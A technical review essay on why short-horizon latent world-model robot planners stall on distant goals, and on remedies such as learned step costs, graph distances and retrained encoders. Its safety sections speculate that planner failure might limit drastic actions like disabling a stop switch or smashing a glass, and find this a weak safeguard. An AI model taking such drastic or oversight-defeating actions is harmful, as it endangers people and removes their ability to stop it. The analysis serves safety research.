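# Stalling of short-horizon latent planners: causes, remedies and value as a safeguard

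## How a robot plans toward a picture of its goal

A latent planner is a program that steers a robot toward a picture of the desired result, called the goal image. To have a cup moved to the left side of a table, for example, an operator gives the program a photograph of the table with the cup already there. Before each movement, the planner searches for the action that should bring the camera's view closest to the goal image. It runs this search inside a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. Such planners work well when the goal is a few movements away. When the goal is farther away, they often stall, go in circles or head the wrong way unless a person supplies intermediate pictures. Engineers treat this as a defect, but it may also limit the harm such a robot can do. Whether it does depends on how the planner's parts produce the failure.

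Most robot-learning systems use a policy instead of a planner. A policy is a network that maps the camera image straight to a movement. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) argue for planning in *Embodied AI Agents*, an overview of research at Meta. A policy that learns by imitation can only reproduce what its demonstrations contained, and one that learns by reinforcement needs real-world trial and error and a reward signal that is very hard to collect. A planner with a world model needs only a new goal image for a new task. However, planning takes more computation, because the search starts again at every step.

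### Encoder, predictor and goal distance

Two systems serve as examples here. V-JEPA 2-AC, built at Meta and described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), moves a real table-top arm with a two-finger gripper. DINO-WM, described in *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), runs in simulation, on tasks such as steering a ball through a maze or pushing a T-shaped block into a given position. The two systems have much the same parts.

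The encoder turns an image into a latent, a long list of numbers. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It divides each frame into a 16 by 16 grid and describes every cell with 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000 numbers per image. DINO-WM uses an existing image encoder, DINOv2, whose latents have about 75,000 numbers. Both teams froze the encoder before training anything else. The encoder determines which scenes count as similar, and its training ended before anyone had chosen a task for the robot.

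The predictor takes the current latent and a proposed action and computes the next latent. In V-JEPA 2-AC, an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. Its predictor has about 300 million parameters and learned from under 62 hours of video in which people steered the same type of arm by remote control. It learned to predict the latent of each next frame in four-second clips. A second training term made it predict two steps in a row, using its first prediction as input to the second, because a planner that looks several steps ahead has to chain predictions this way. The clips included failed attempts and carried no rewards or task descriptions, so the predictor learned how actions change the scene without any information about which outcomes are desirable. DINO-WM's predictor is far smaller, with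 roughly 19 million parameters, and Zhou and colleagues trained it separately for each environment on recorded trajectories, including 18,500 for the T-shaped block.

What remains is a cost, a number that says how good a candidate plan is. In both systems the cost is the goal distance, the gap between the predicted latent and the latent of the goal image. V-JEPA 2-AC computes it as

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

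Here $z$ is the latent of the current image, $s$ the current pose of the gripper, $a_{1:T}$ a candidate sequence of $T$ actions, $P$ the latent that the predictor arrives at after those $T$ steps, and $z_g$ the latent of the goal image. The subscript 1 stands for the L1 distance: subtract the two lists number by number, drop the minus signs and add up. DINO-WM squares the differences instead:

$$\mathcal{C} = \lVert \hat{z}_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

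The two formulas can rank plans differently because DINO-WM's squares each mismatch, which gives large ones more weight. Suppose one plan ends with four numbers each off by 1, and another with a single number off by 3. The L1 distances are 4 and 3, so V-JEPA 2-AC's formula ranks the second plan higher. The squared distances are 4 and 9, so DINO-WM's formula ranks the first plan higher.

For safety, the formulas' similarities matter more than their differences. Both score only the last predicted latent, not the route to it, and neither has a term for force, breakage or proximity to people. Fung and colleagues point out that a planner's objective can include penalties besides distance to the goal, but these two systems, as published, use none.

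### Searching for the actions

No formula gives the best action, so the program must search for it. Both systems use the cross-entropy method (CEM), a general optimisation technique from the 1990s that samples candidates, keeps the best and samples again around them. With the settings Assran and colleagues used on the robot, one search runs as follows.

1. The program draws 800 candidate actions at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on "no movement".
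2. For each candidate, the predictor computes the latent that should result.
3. The program measures the goal distance of all 800 predictions and keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest.
4. It computes the mean and the spread of those 10 and uses them as the distribution for the next draw.
5. After ten rounds it returns the mean of the final distribution, and the robot carries out that action.

In early rounds the candidates scatter widely. If the goal image shows the gripper further left, most of the surviving candidates move it left, and the next 800 cluster around those.

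The horizon, the number of steps the planner imagines before it scores a plan, is 1 in this setup, so each search covers a single movement. Ten rounds of 800 candidates require 8,000 predictions, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. That is slow for a robot, but when the same team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a world model that generates video frames, each action took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. At that speed, a complete pick-and-place attempt would have taken over an hour.

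Assran and colleagues also limit the size of each movement. They sample movements from a region of radius 0.075 metres around zero and give the resulting maximum as about 13 cm per action. (These figures are consistent if the limit applies to each axis separately, since moving 7.5 cm along all three axes at once covers 13 cm. The paper calls the region an L1 ball, which would strictly allow only 7.5 cm.) They say the cap is for accuracy, because large movements are unlike most of the models' training data. The cap also restrains the arm somewhat, but it limits only the length of each movement, not its effect, and 13 cm is enough to push a glass off a table.

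Other planners of this family use different search settings. Zhou and colleagues report 53 seconds for a search with 100 candidates and 10 rounds. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of a much smaller model in a simulated two-room environment, uses 300 candidates, 30 rounds and 30 survivors, with a horizon of 5. Each planned action in that study lasts five simulation steps, so the planner predicts 25 steps ahead. Horizons are therefore hard to compare across systems by number alone, since one step may last a fifth of a second or several seconds, depending on how the designers defined it.

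CEM has the advantage of needing only the value of the cost at the sampled points, not its slope. Zhou and colleagues also tried gradient descent, which adjusts the actions step by step in the direction that lowers the cost. Without any correction along the way, gradient descent solved 22% of the maze tasks and 28% of the block-pushing tasks, while CEM solved 80% and 86%. But CEM is biased against plans that look poor at first and need several unusual actions in the right order. Each round samples around the best plans from the previous one, so these plans are unlikely to survive the early rounds.

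### Acting, looking and planning again

After the robot carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new image, the encoder turns it into a new latent, and the search starts again. This is replanning, which control engineers call model predictive control. A plan with a horizon of 1 contains only one action, but a planner with a longer horizon may carry out just the first action or the first few and discard the rest.

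Zhou and colleagues ran DINO-WM with and without replanning. Replanning raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in the maze, from 74% to 96% in an environment where the agent must pass through a door in a wall, and from 86% to 90% in block-pushing.

Replanning helps by correcting for bad predictions. In one of the tests that Assran and colleagues plotted, the correct movement was 10 cm along one axis, but V-JEPA 2-AC's goal distance was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. A robot that planned only once would have stopped well short. With replanning, the robot starts its next search from a new image of the gripper's actual position and covers part of the remaining distance. Replanning does not correct errors in the goal distance itself. If the goal distance is lowest for a wrong movement from some position, it will be lowest for that movement again the next time the robot is there.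 A region to which the robot keeps returning for this reason is a latent trap.

### Reaching for a point and moving a cup

The simplest task for V-JEPA 2-AC is reaching, in which the arm must move its gripper to the position shown in the goal image. In the three runs that Assran and colleagues plotted, the gripper moved closer to its target at every step and ended less than 4 cm away. In the wider evaluation, the system succeeded in every reaching trial in two laboratories, neither of which appears in the training video. The system used a single uncalibrated camera throughout.

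The arm moved somewhat askew at every step because the model has to infer from the image alone which way "left" and "forward" point for the arm. It infers them with a rotation error that grows almost in proportion to the camera's angle around the table. The team tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked. Even with this error, an action that points roughly the right way reduces the distance to the goal, and the next one reduces it further. In the case they mapped, the goal distance around the starting point also formed a smooth bowl with a single bottom, which is about the easiest shape to search.

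Reaching is a greedy task, meaning that a robot can finish it by always taking the step with the best immediate result. Assran and colleagues describe all the tasks they tested as "relatively greedy" and say this is why a horizon of 1 was enough. Longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time.

Picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere is different, because the distance to the goal may have to rise before it can fall. In a simplified example, the cup starts on the left of the table and the open gripper hovers on the right. The goal image shows the cup on the right, with the open gripper above it. A misplaced gripper adds 6 to the goal distance and a misplaced cup adds 4. The distance starts at 4, because the gripper already matches the image and the cup does not. The gripper must move left to fetch the cup, and the distance has risen to 10 by the time it arrives. The distance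 falls only once the gripper has grasped the cup and is carrying it back, and it finally reaches 0. A planner with a horizon of 1 compares staying put with moving slightly left, and it stays put because moving left increases the distance. Starting the gripper somewhere else does not help much, because the quickest way to lower the distance is then to move the empty gripper to its position in the goal image, where the planner faces the same choice.

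A task is non-greedy if, along every successful sequence of actions, the goal distance $d_t$ after $t$ actions rises for a while before falling to its minimum. It is greedy if $d_t$ never rises along at least one successful sequence. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta and several universities, gives a second example, using drawers. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner succeeded at two of seven drawer tasks, the ones that need only a straight push or pull. It failed when the gripper had to do something else first, such as moving down before moving sideways. It never succeeded at moving a cup when given only the final picture, although it usually does with intermediate pictures.

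The definition uses distance between latents, not physical distance, so a task with the same table, cup and arm can be greedy with one encoder and non-greedy with another. The number of steps to the goal does not determine whether a task is greedy either. A long straight reach may take many steps and still be greedy, while reaching a cup only 20 cm away could be non-greedy because it requires a detour.

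### Flat and hierarchical planners

V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM are flat planners, meaning that each uses one model at one timescale and plans directly toward the goal image it receives. A hierarchical planner adds a coarser level that plans further ahead in bigger steps and sets a subgoal, an intermediate latent on the way to the final goal. The finer level then tries to reach that subgoal.

The robot version of the planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* has a coarse level and a fine level. The coarse model, trained on segments of up to four seconds, predicts from one waypoint to the next using "macro-actions", each of which compresses a sequence of ordinary actions into four numbers. At every step, CEM first searches for two macro-actions that bring the coarse prediction close to the goal image. The latent predicted after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal. A second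 CEM search then looks for two ordinary actions that bring the fine model's prediction close to the subgoal. The robot carries out one action, and both levels plan again.

Because the two models share one encoder, the coarse level's prediction can replace the goal image in the fine level's distance formula, with no other change to the fine level. The fine level still plans greedily over a short horizon, but its target is now close enough for this to work. In the cup example, a useful subgoal would be the gripper around the cup on the left, and moving left reduces the distance to that subgoal from the first step.

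Fung and colleagues also describe a looser kind of hierarchy, in which the upper level reasons about states like "the drawer is open" over seconds or minutes and leaves the motion to a lower level. The field is fairly clearly moving toward hierarchical planners. Zhou and colleagues listed a hierarchical structure as a possible extension of their work in 2024, and by April 2026 one was running on a real robot arm. *H-JEPA* (2026), published in October, trains several levels together and gives each its own latent space. It plans better than a flat planner with less computation, but the paper does not test it in closed-loop control of a physical robot.

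### What the failure might protect against

The harm at issue is drastic action, meaning an action with large or irreversible effects that the task did not call for, such as breaking an obstacle or disabling a stop switch. An action can be drastic whether or not it is intended, so shattering a glass counts even if the arm hit it because the predictor missed it, rather than because the planner found a route through it.

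The goal distance gives some reason to think that a flat planner with a short horizon will avoid at least part of this. Disabling a stop switch does not make the scene look more like a picture of a cup on a table. If it helps at all, it helps later, by keeping the robot running. That makes it a detour, like the trip to fetch the cup, and a planner that cannot find one is unlikely to find the other except by accident. But some drastic actions lie on the direct route. If a glass stands directly between the gripper and its target, each step toward the target is also a step toward the glass. The goal image offers a little protection, because it presumably shows the glass upright, so a predicted toppled glass adds to the distance. This works only if the predictor predicts the fall and the encoder captures it, and it does not protect objects outside the camera's view.

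Does a planner's failure on distant goals protect anyone, and if so, will that protection last once planners look further ahead or set their own subgoals?

A robot can fail to reach its goal in several ways, which carry different risks. It may stand still, which is usually the mildest outcome, though an arm that freezes while holding something hot or heavy is a hazard. It may repeat the same few movements, touching the same objects for as long as it has power. Or it may move away from the goal, into a part of the room that nobody cleared because nobody expected the arm to go there. A success rate counts all of these as zero because it measures only how often the planner finished its task. To support a claim that failure offers protection, researchers also need to record where the robot went and what it touched.

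## Why the distance to the goal misleads the planner

The goal distance measures how similar the current and goal images are in the encoder's latent space. The planner uses this similarity as a stand-in for the number of actions left in the task. It works well near the goal, as in V-JEPA 2-AC's reaching tests, but can fail farther away for two reasons. First, the task may be non-greedy, for example because an obstacle blocks the direct route, a problem much older than latent planners. Second, latent distance may hardly increase with physical distance beyond a certain range, so it gives the planner no guidance even across an empty floor.

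### Traps in potential fields

In the 1980s, roboticists began to steer mobile robots with potential fields, in which imaginary forces pull the robot toward its target and push it away from obstacles. *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) describes a version that ran on CARMEL, a robot at the University of Michigan. CARMEL kept a grid map of its surroundings, and every cell that probably contained an obstacle pushed the robot away. The push was stronger when an obstacle was more likely, and it decreased with the square of the distance to the cell. The target pulled with a constant force, and the robot steered in the direction of the combined force.

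A robot that steers like this can get stuck in a dead end, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle. The target pulls it forward, the wall pushes it back, and every way out starts by leading away from the target. Such a spot is a local minimum, a point from which every small step looks worse although a much better point exists elsewhere. The push from two door posts could also turn the robot away from an open doorway, and in a narrow corridor CARMEL swung from side to side until it hit something. Koren and Borenstein first tried rules of thumb for escaping traps, but these tended to produce roundabout paths. They then added a separate planner that computed a new route whenever the robot got stuck. They eventually abandoned potential fields, largely because of the swinging.

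Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, constructed fields without such traps, which they call navigation functions. A navigation function has a single minimum, at the destination, and takes its highest value along the edges of the obstacles. A robot that follows it downhill reaches the destination without a collision from almost every starting point. The exceptions are a few starts from which the robot would come to rest on a saddle, and no smooth controller with fixed rules can avoid these exceptions. *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992) adds that such a function exists for any robot and any obstacle course, and gives a formula for one family of them. But the construction needs a complete description of the free space in advance, an assumption that Rimon and Koditschek call "obviously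 unrealistic".

*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) attributes the failure of latent planners on distant goals to the same problem: the way to the goal may first lead away from it. The comparison with CARMEL fits walls and dead ends, but in a latent planner the pull toward the goal can itself point the wrong way. CARMEL's target always pulled in the right direction, and only the obstacles distorted the sum.

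### How the goal distance fades

The clearest measurements of this come from LeWorldModel, a small world model with 18 million parameters and latents of 192 numbers. Its encoder and predictor learn together from pixels, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM use frozen encoders. Its goal distance is the same sum of squared differences that DINO-WM uses. Its simplest task is TwoRoom, in which a dot has to move around a square arena divided into two rooms by a wall with one door.

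Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published description because it seemed oddly weak on this easy task. Each test starts from a frame of a recorded run and uses a later frame of the same run as the goal image. The published material contains two conflicting versions of the test. In the short version, the goal lies 25 steps after the start and the planner has 50 steps to reach it; in the long version, these numbers are 100 and 150. With LeWorldModel's released trained weights, the planner reached 84% of the goals in the short test and 14% in the long one. With Singh's rebuilt model, it reached 94% and 26%.

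However, the long test uses an unusual sample of goals. The recordings are at most 101 frames long, so a goal 100 steps ahead can come only from runs where the recorded dot ran out of time.

The predictor was good enough, at least on recorded actions, although its errors accumulate as it chains predictions. In the follow-up study, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh fed it recorded actions and compared the latents it predicted with the latents of the frames that actually followed. After 25 steps, which is as far as the planner looks ahead, its error was 9% of the error one would make by assuming that nothing had moved. After 75 steps, it was still only 19%.

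Singh then tested the goal distance without any planning, by encoding images of the dot at recorded positions and comparing 7,140 pairs of them.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The latent distance between pairs less than 20 units apart already averages 77% of the highest value in the table. It levels off by about 80 units and falls beyond about 120. The fall is under 4%, but CEM only ranks candidates, so a small difference that consistently favors the wrong ones can mislead it as much as a large one. A dot 130 units from its goal may lower its cost by moving farther away.

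The planner's results match the table. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. Of the 37 failures in the long test, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began, with a median of 1.41 times the original distance. In most failures, then, the dot moved to another part of the arena, which is worse than standing still.

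Singh also compared four trained versions of the model. The better a version's latent distances ranked true distances, the larger the share of distant goals its planner reached, from 14% for the worst to 80% for the best. Accuracy at predicting the next step was a poor guide to planning success. The version that reached 80% of the distant goals had the largest known prediction error, while the most accurate version reached 26%. Singh says that success fell as accuracy rose, but the figures do not quite support this, since the original authors' weights ranked in the middle for accuracy and last in planning. The four versions differ in several training settings, so the comparison does not show what caused the better distances.

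### Readable, but with little influence

The encoder recorded the dot's position almost perfectly in the latents, but the goal distance barely reflected it. Singh fitted a linear formula that reads the dot's position from the latent, using 350 positions, and tested it on another 150. The formula explained 99% of the variation (R² 0.9922) and was off by 1.72 units on average.

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, explain how this is possible. Squared distance adds up the squared differences along all the directions in which latents vary, so each direction counts in proportion to its variance. A linear formula can pick out a faint direction and amplify it, but the goal distance takes every direction at its existing size. Suppose $k$ of a latent's $n$ numbers encode the position, with a spread of $\alpha$, while the rest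 vary independently of position with a spread of 1. The correlation between squared latent distance and squared true distance is then

$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{n-k}{\alpha^4 k}\right)^{-1/2}$$

With LeWorldModel's 192 numbers, two of them for position, and equal spread in all of them ($\alpha = 1$), this gives a correlation of only 0.10. If the position numbers have half the spread of the others, the correlation drops to 0.03. In both cases a linear formula could still recover the position exactly. One term in LeWorldModel's training objective pushes the latents toward roughly equal spread in every direction, to stop the encoder from giving all images the same latent.

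*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in LeWorldModel and found that the directions from which one can read the dot's position account for less than 1% of the goal distance.

In TwoRoom, the other directions can hardly contain irrelevant detail, because the image depends only on the position of the dot. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they contain the position again in a bent form, because the latents lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the 192-dimensional space. The surface is like a map printed on a crumpled sheet of paper. Points that are close on the map are also close in space, but points at opposite ends of the map may end up close together too, where the paper folds back. To check this, the team made flat maps of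 the latents with several standard methods. Three methods that rely only on near neighbours recovered the layout of the two rooms, while two that use straight-line distances or directions across the whole space folded the layout onto itself.

The folds also explain why the planner gets stuck in particular places, which Singh's averages cannot show. You and colleagues placed the dot at each of 1,882 permitted positions and computed the goal distance from there. For one start and goal that they examined closely, the rank correlation between the goal distance and the length of the shortest route was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole arena. Every goal had a basin of low goal distance around it, as it should, but there were other basins far away. In every failed run the dot became trapped in one region for the rest of the attempt. One run ended in a band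 along a far corner of the starting room, another against the room's far wall, and a third in a pocket beside the doorway, all between 83 and 109 pixels from the goal along the shortest route. These false basins are latent traps, and unlike CARMEL's dead ends, they can form without an obstacle.

Quadrupling the number of candidates per round raised success on the most distant goals by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of four tasks. When the cost function is misleading, a more thorough search mostly finds the same wrong minimum.

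### Changing the cost and nothing else

If the information is present but the goal distance doesn't use it, another cost function might. Singh tried two, without changing the encoder, the predictor, the search or the horizon. The first computes a position from each latent with the linear formula and measures the straight-line distance between the two positions. The second is a small network that takes two latents and estimates how many steps apart they are. It was trained without position data, on pairs of frames from the same recording, with the number of frames between them as the correct answer. The table shows the results in the long test on Singh's own copy of the model. Its middle column compares pairs of points in different rooms with pairs the same distance apart in one room.

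| Cost | Cost across the wall relative to the same room | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 1.24 | 98% |

The middle row separates the two problems. Straight-line distance ignores the wall, yet using it removed 31 of the 37 failures, so most of the trouble in TwoRoom came from the fading signal rather than from the wall. The step-counting network was worse at estimating straight-line distance but did better still, because its estimates rise when a wall lies between two points. It reached 98% of nearby goals too, so it did not sacrifice them.

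This matters for safety because the planner still looked only 25 steps ahead, yet it reached goals that it had almost always missed before. A short horizon is therefore a weak safeguard if the cost contains long-range information. However, the test does not show that a good cost can replace a long horizon at every distance. The repaired planner typically arrived after 24 to 49 steps, so goals "100 steps away" were less than 50 steps away for a dot heading for them, or at most about twice the planner's horizon.

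The repair worked less well on the original weights. The distance between decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but a step-counting network trained on both real and predicted latents reached only 34%. Singh attributes the shortfall to this version's predictor, which makes larger errors. The network has to estimate steps from predicted latents during planning, and when it was trained only on latents of real frames, its estimates were 74% less accurate on predicted latents than on real ones, compared with 3% for Singh's own copy. But this can only be part of the explanation. For the network that reached 34%, accuracy dropped by just 11%, and it still reached only half as many goals as the distance between decoded positions.

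Singh's study covers one simple environment, with 50 test runs per setting and a single training run per version. Reading off a position works only where a few numbers describe the whole situation, as with a dot in an arena but not a cluttered kitchen. Learned step counts should apply more widely, and Li and colleagues had published much the same idea three months earlier. Their version raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 7.0% to 96.7%, with three trained models and all test recordings excluded from the training data. When they shuffled the step counts in the training data, success fell to zero, so the gain came from the information about time.

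Li and colleagues also found several cases where the repair failed. A network trained only on frames up to 50 steps apart reached 35% success, even with plenty of data. When the recordings covered the doorway badly, success was 0%, and better coverage raised it to 100%. The network did not work when a wall ran in an unfamiliar direction, and its benefits were much less clear on PushT, the task with the T-shaped block. A distance learned this way reflects only the recorded routes, so two scenes can be rated as far apart just because the recordings took an indirect route between them.

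### Measuring along the surface

You and colleagues' cost needs no further training at all. They encode 5,000 frames from the training recordings and link two of them whenever each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. This produces a network of short links that follows the curved surface, much as roads follow a landscape. The distance between two latents is then the length of the shortest route through the network:

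$$C = \min_{i,j}\left(\lVert \hat{z}_T - v_i \rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - z_g \rVert\right)$$

Here $\hat{z}_T$ is the predicted latent and $z_g$ is the latent of the goal image. $v_i$ is one of the four stored latents nearest to $\hat{z}_T$, and $v_j$ is one of the four nearest to $z_g$. The program computes $D_{ij}$, the length of the shortest route between $v_i$ and $v_j$, in advance. When the prediction is very close to the goal, the program uses the straight-line distance instead. A search takes at most 7% longer than before.

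The team tested this on four simulated tasks, TwoRoom, Reacher, Cube and PushT. In Reacher, a two-part arm has to reach a given pose, and in Cube, a gripper moves a cube. The farthest goals were 75 steps ahead in TwoRoom and 100 in the others.

| Task | 25 steps: latent distance | 25 steps: graph distance | Farthest goals: latent distance | Farthest goals: graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91.4% | 99.8% | 27.3% | 94.6% |
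| Reacher | 99.6% | 99.4% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Cube | 47.6% | 57.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| PushT | 90.6% | 91.2% | 12.8% | 27.9% |

A control experiment supports the idea of a curved surface. Most of the gain disappeared when straight lines replaced the routes between the same 5,000 stored latents. The graph distance also kept its lead on TwoRoom, Cube and distant PushT goals when an exact simulator replaced the predictor.

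Even so, the planner missed about half of the distant goals in Cube and nearly three quarters of those in PushT. You et al. suspect that contact is the reason. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same in an image as one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder places the two scenes close together, any distance that relies on near neighbours will treat them as nearly the same.

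In TwoRoom, the graph can also link positions through the wall if it has too few stored latents or too many links per latent, because the encoder can map positions on opposite sides to similar latents. With such graphs, the planner succeeded on 45% to 73% of distant goals, compared with 96% with the standard graph. In a repeat with a newly trained model, even the standard recipe produced two links through the wall. The planner then solved 16% of the cases whose route used those links and 96% of the rest. A single false link can therefore make the planner fail again on one set of goals while average success stays high, which would make the problem easy to overlook in testing.

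### Learning from the planner's own attempts

LeWorldModel's encoder learned from TwoRoom itself, but distances from large general-purpose encoders can have similar faults. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) found them with I-JEPA and with DINOv2, the encoder DINO-WM uses. The I-JEPA experiments used two simulated tasks: DotWall, which closely resembles TwoRoom, and PointMaze, in which a ball has to get around a U-shaped corridor.

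The proposed remedy is an adapter, a small network that modifies both latents just before the planner compares them. The encoder and world model stay frozen, and the adapter initially leaves the latents unchanged. Training starts close to the goal, where the original goal distance already works.

1. The planner makes a series of attempts from starting points near each training goal.
2. In each successful attempt, later images should generally be closer to the goal than earlier ones. The program pairs them up accordingly, after cutting out loops.
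3. It also uses failed attempts, by ranking their images according to how closely they resemble those on successful routes.
4. It adjusts the adapter until the better image in each pair has the lower cost.
5. After three rounds, it adds starting points farther from the goal and repeats the process with the improved cost.

For a pair with earlier image $e$ and later image $l$, the adapter minimises

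$$\max\{0,\; m + c(l, g) - c(e, g)\}$$

where $c$ is the adapted distance to the goal $g$ and $m$ a required margin. The penalty disappears once the later image is closer by at least $m$. The program therefore needs to know whether an attempt succeeded, but nobody has to define progress for it.

In DotWall, success rose from 27 to 49 out of 50 test cases, which used ten goals not used to train the adapter. In the 23 cases where the wall blocked the straight path, it rose from 4 to 22. In PointMaze, it rose from 41 to 48 out of 50.

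Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and the door to new positions and checked how often the adapted cost ranked two positions correctly by the length of the legal route. The figure rose from 71.9% to 85.8%. For positions on the far side of the wall, it rose from 48.5%, which is about chance, to 77.1%. These results are encouraging, but they test only the cost, because the planner was not run in the new layouts.

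The main drawback is the number of attempts needed for training. The DotWall adapter took 6,121 attempts to train, for a ball whose state can be described by two numbers. Each additional number multiplies the starting points needed. A simulator can easily run thousands of attempts, but a physical arm would have to carry out each one, including those that fail.

### Retraining the encoder

A more thorough approach is to train the encoder so that ordinary distances between its latents reflect the remaining work. The planner then needs no extra component, but this approach requires a new encoder and a new predictor, since the old predictor was trained on different latents.

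*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) takes its training signal from reinforcement learning. (JEPA world models, which include LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC, predict latents instead of pixels.) The agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step it spends away from the goal, and the encoder learns to make the distance between a scene and the goal equal to the total penalty still to come. To do this, it is trained to make the distance from each frame equal to 1 plus a slightly reduced version of the distance from the next frame. The training gives more weight to transitions that turned out better than expected, which moves the estimates toward the shortest route rather than the average one.

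The best variant uses a quasi-distance, in which the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. Compared with an encoder trained for prediction in the usual way, it raised success from 55% to 71% in a wall task with small movements, from 89% to 96% with larger movements, and from 54% to 63% in unfamiliar mazes. An ordinary distance gave smaller gains, and in the mazes success fell to 49%. Training the encoder for value and prediction together gave worse results than training it for value alone.

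Destrade and colleagues say that the learned distances are probably still inaccurate far from the goal. The training data contain few examples of any given distant pair, and the discounting that keeps the sums finite also shrinks the differences between long distances. If each further step counts for 98% of the one before (a figure chosen here for illustration), the distance to a goal $n$ steps away is $(1 - 0.98^n)/0.02$. Going from 50 to 51 steps then adds 0.36 to the distance, but going from 200 to 201 adds less than 0.02. The distance still grows with every step, but so slowly far from the goal that small errors in the estimate could again mislead the planner.

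SCALE, the method of Hu and colleagues, supplies the correct distances directly. During training, a simulator provides the true state, such as the position and angle of a block, and an extra term rewards the encoder when distances between latents correlate with distances between true states. After training, the planner works from images alone. Averaged over several search budgets, the success rate with an improved version of CEM rose by 10.2 percentage points in TwoRoom and by 2.5 to 6.5 points in four other tasks. With ordinary CEM, it rose by 11.7 points in TwoRoom and by 0.3 to 3.2 points in the other tasks.

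Hu and colleagues also trained an encoder to make the true state easy to read, without requiring the state to influence the distances. This helped less than SCALE on four of the five tasks, which fits the argument about faint directions, but slightly more on PushT. Good agreement between latent and true distances does not guarantee good planning. On PushT, DINO-WM's latent distances agree with the true distances far better than LeWorldModel's (a rank correlation of 0.70 against 0.13), yet DINO-WM succeeded less often in the same tests, at 52% against 64%. Its predictions were also much less accurate than LeWorldModel's on that task.

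SCALE measures the distance between two states in a straight line, so it treats two points on either side of a wall as close, as happens with Singh's decoded positions. DINO-WM, which lacks SCALE's training, did better in TwoRoom, at 98% against SCALE's 93%. SCALE also needs the true state of every training image, which a simulator can provide but ordinary video cannot.

The larger gains in TwoRoom came from methods that did not change the encoder, but the groups used different goals and budgets, so their percentages are not directly comparable. All of the tests were in simulation, and none involved V-JEPA 2-AC or a real cup. The results on Cube and PushT suggest that grasping and pushing will be harder to fix than navigation.

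A better cost gets the planner unstuck but does not make it more careful, because none of the replacements includes a term for damage and nearly all of them are symmetric. The number of frames between two images is the same in both directions, and so is the length of a route through You and colleagues' graph. If a recording shows a glass standing upright and, a second later, in pieces, such a cost would tend to place the two scenes close together whichever is the goal. You and colleagues acknowledge that their graph cannot represent changes that go only one way. The quasi-distance of Destrade and colleagues could in principle represent such changes, but they tested it only on agents moving around walls and mazes, with no breakable objects.

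## How far ahead the planner looks

A better cost function can get a planner around an obstacle. So can a longer horizon, if it lets the plans extend past the point where the route turns back toward the goal.

An agent on a grid stands at (0,0) and has to reach (0,2), two squares up. A long wall fills row 1, and its only gap is at x = 4. At each step the agent can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and its world model predicts every move correctly. The cost of a plan is the squared distance between its last square and the goal, so staying put costs 4. The way round takes ten steps, and the cost changes along it like this:

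| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With a horizon of 4, the correct first four moves have a cost of 20, compared with 4 for staying put. At horizons from 1 to 7, no plan has a cost below 4, so the agent stays put. At 8, the detour ties with staying put. At 9, the detour's cost falls to 1, and the agent sets off and solves the task.

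That assumes the search finds the plan. Nine steps with five choices each allow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 sequences, and exactly one ends closer to the goal than the agent began. Singh's planner scores 9,000 sequences before each decision. If it drew them at random, it would have about a 0.5% chance of including the right one. CEM does not draw at random, but its bias against plans that look poor at first is a disadvantage here. A sequence that takes the right route but wastes two moves ends at a cost of 9, so it scores worse than every sequence that ends back at the start. Moving the gap one square farther away adds two steps to the horizon and multiplies the number of sequences by 25. A route-finding program would avoid this growth by keeping a list of the squares it has already reached, but CEM searches over actions and keeps no such list.

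### Measuring the useful range

No map shows how far ahead a planner for a robot arm must look. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) instead measured how far away a target can be before a planner stops identifying good actions. They trained predictors on five frozen encoders, including DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1. Most of their tests use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or turning a tap.

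1. Pick a moment in a successful run by a scripted expert, and take the actions the expert carried out next.
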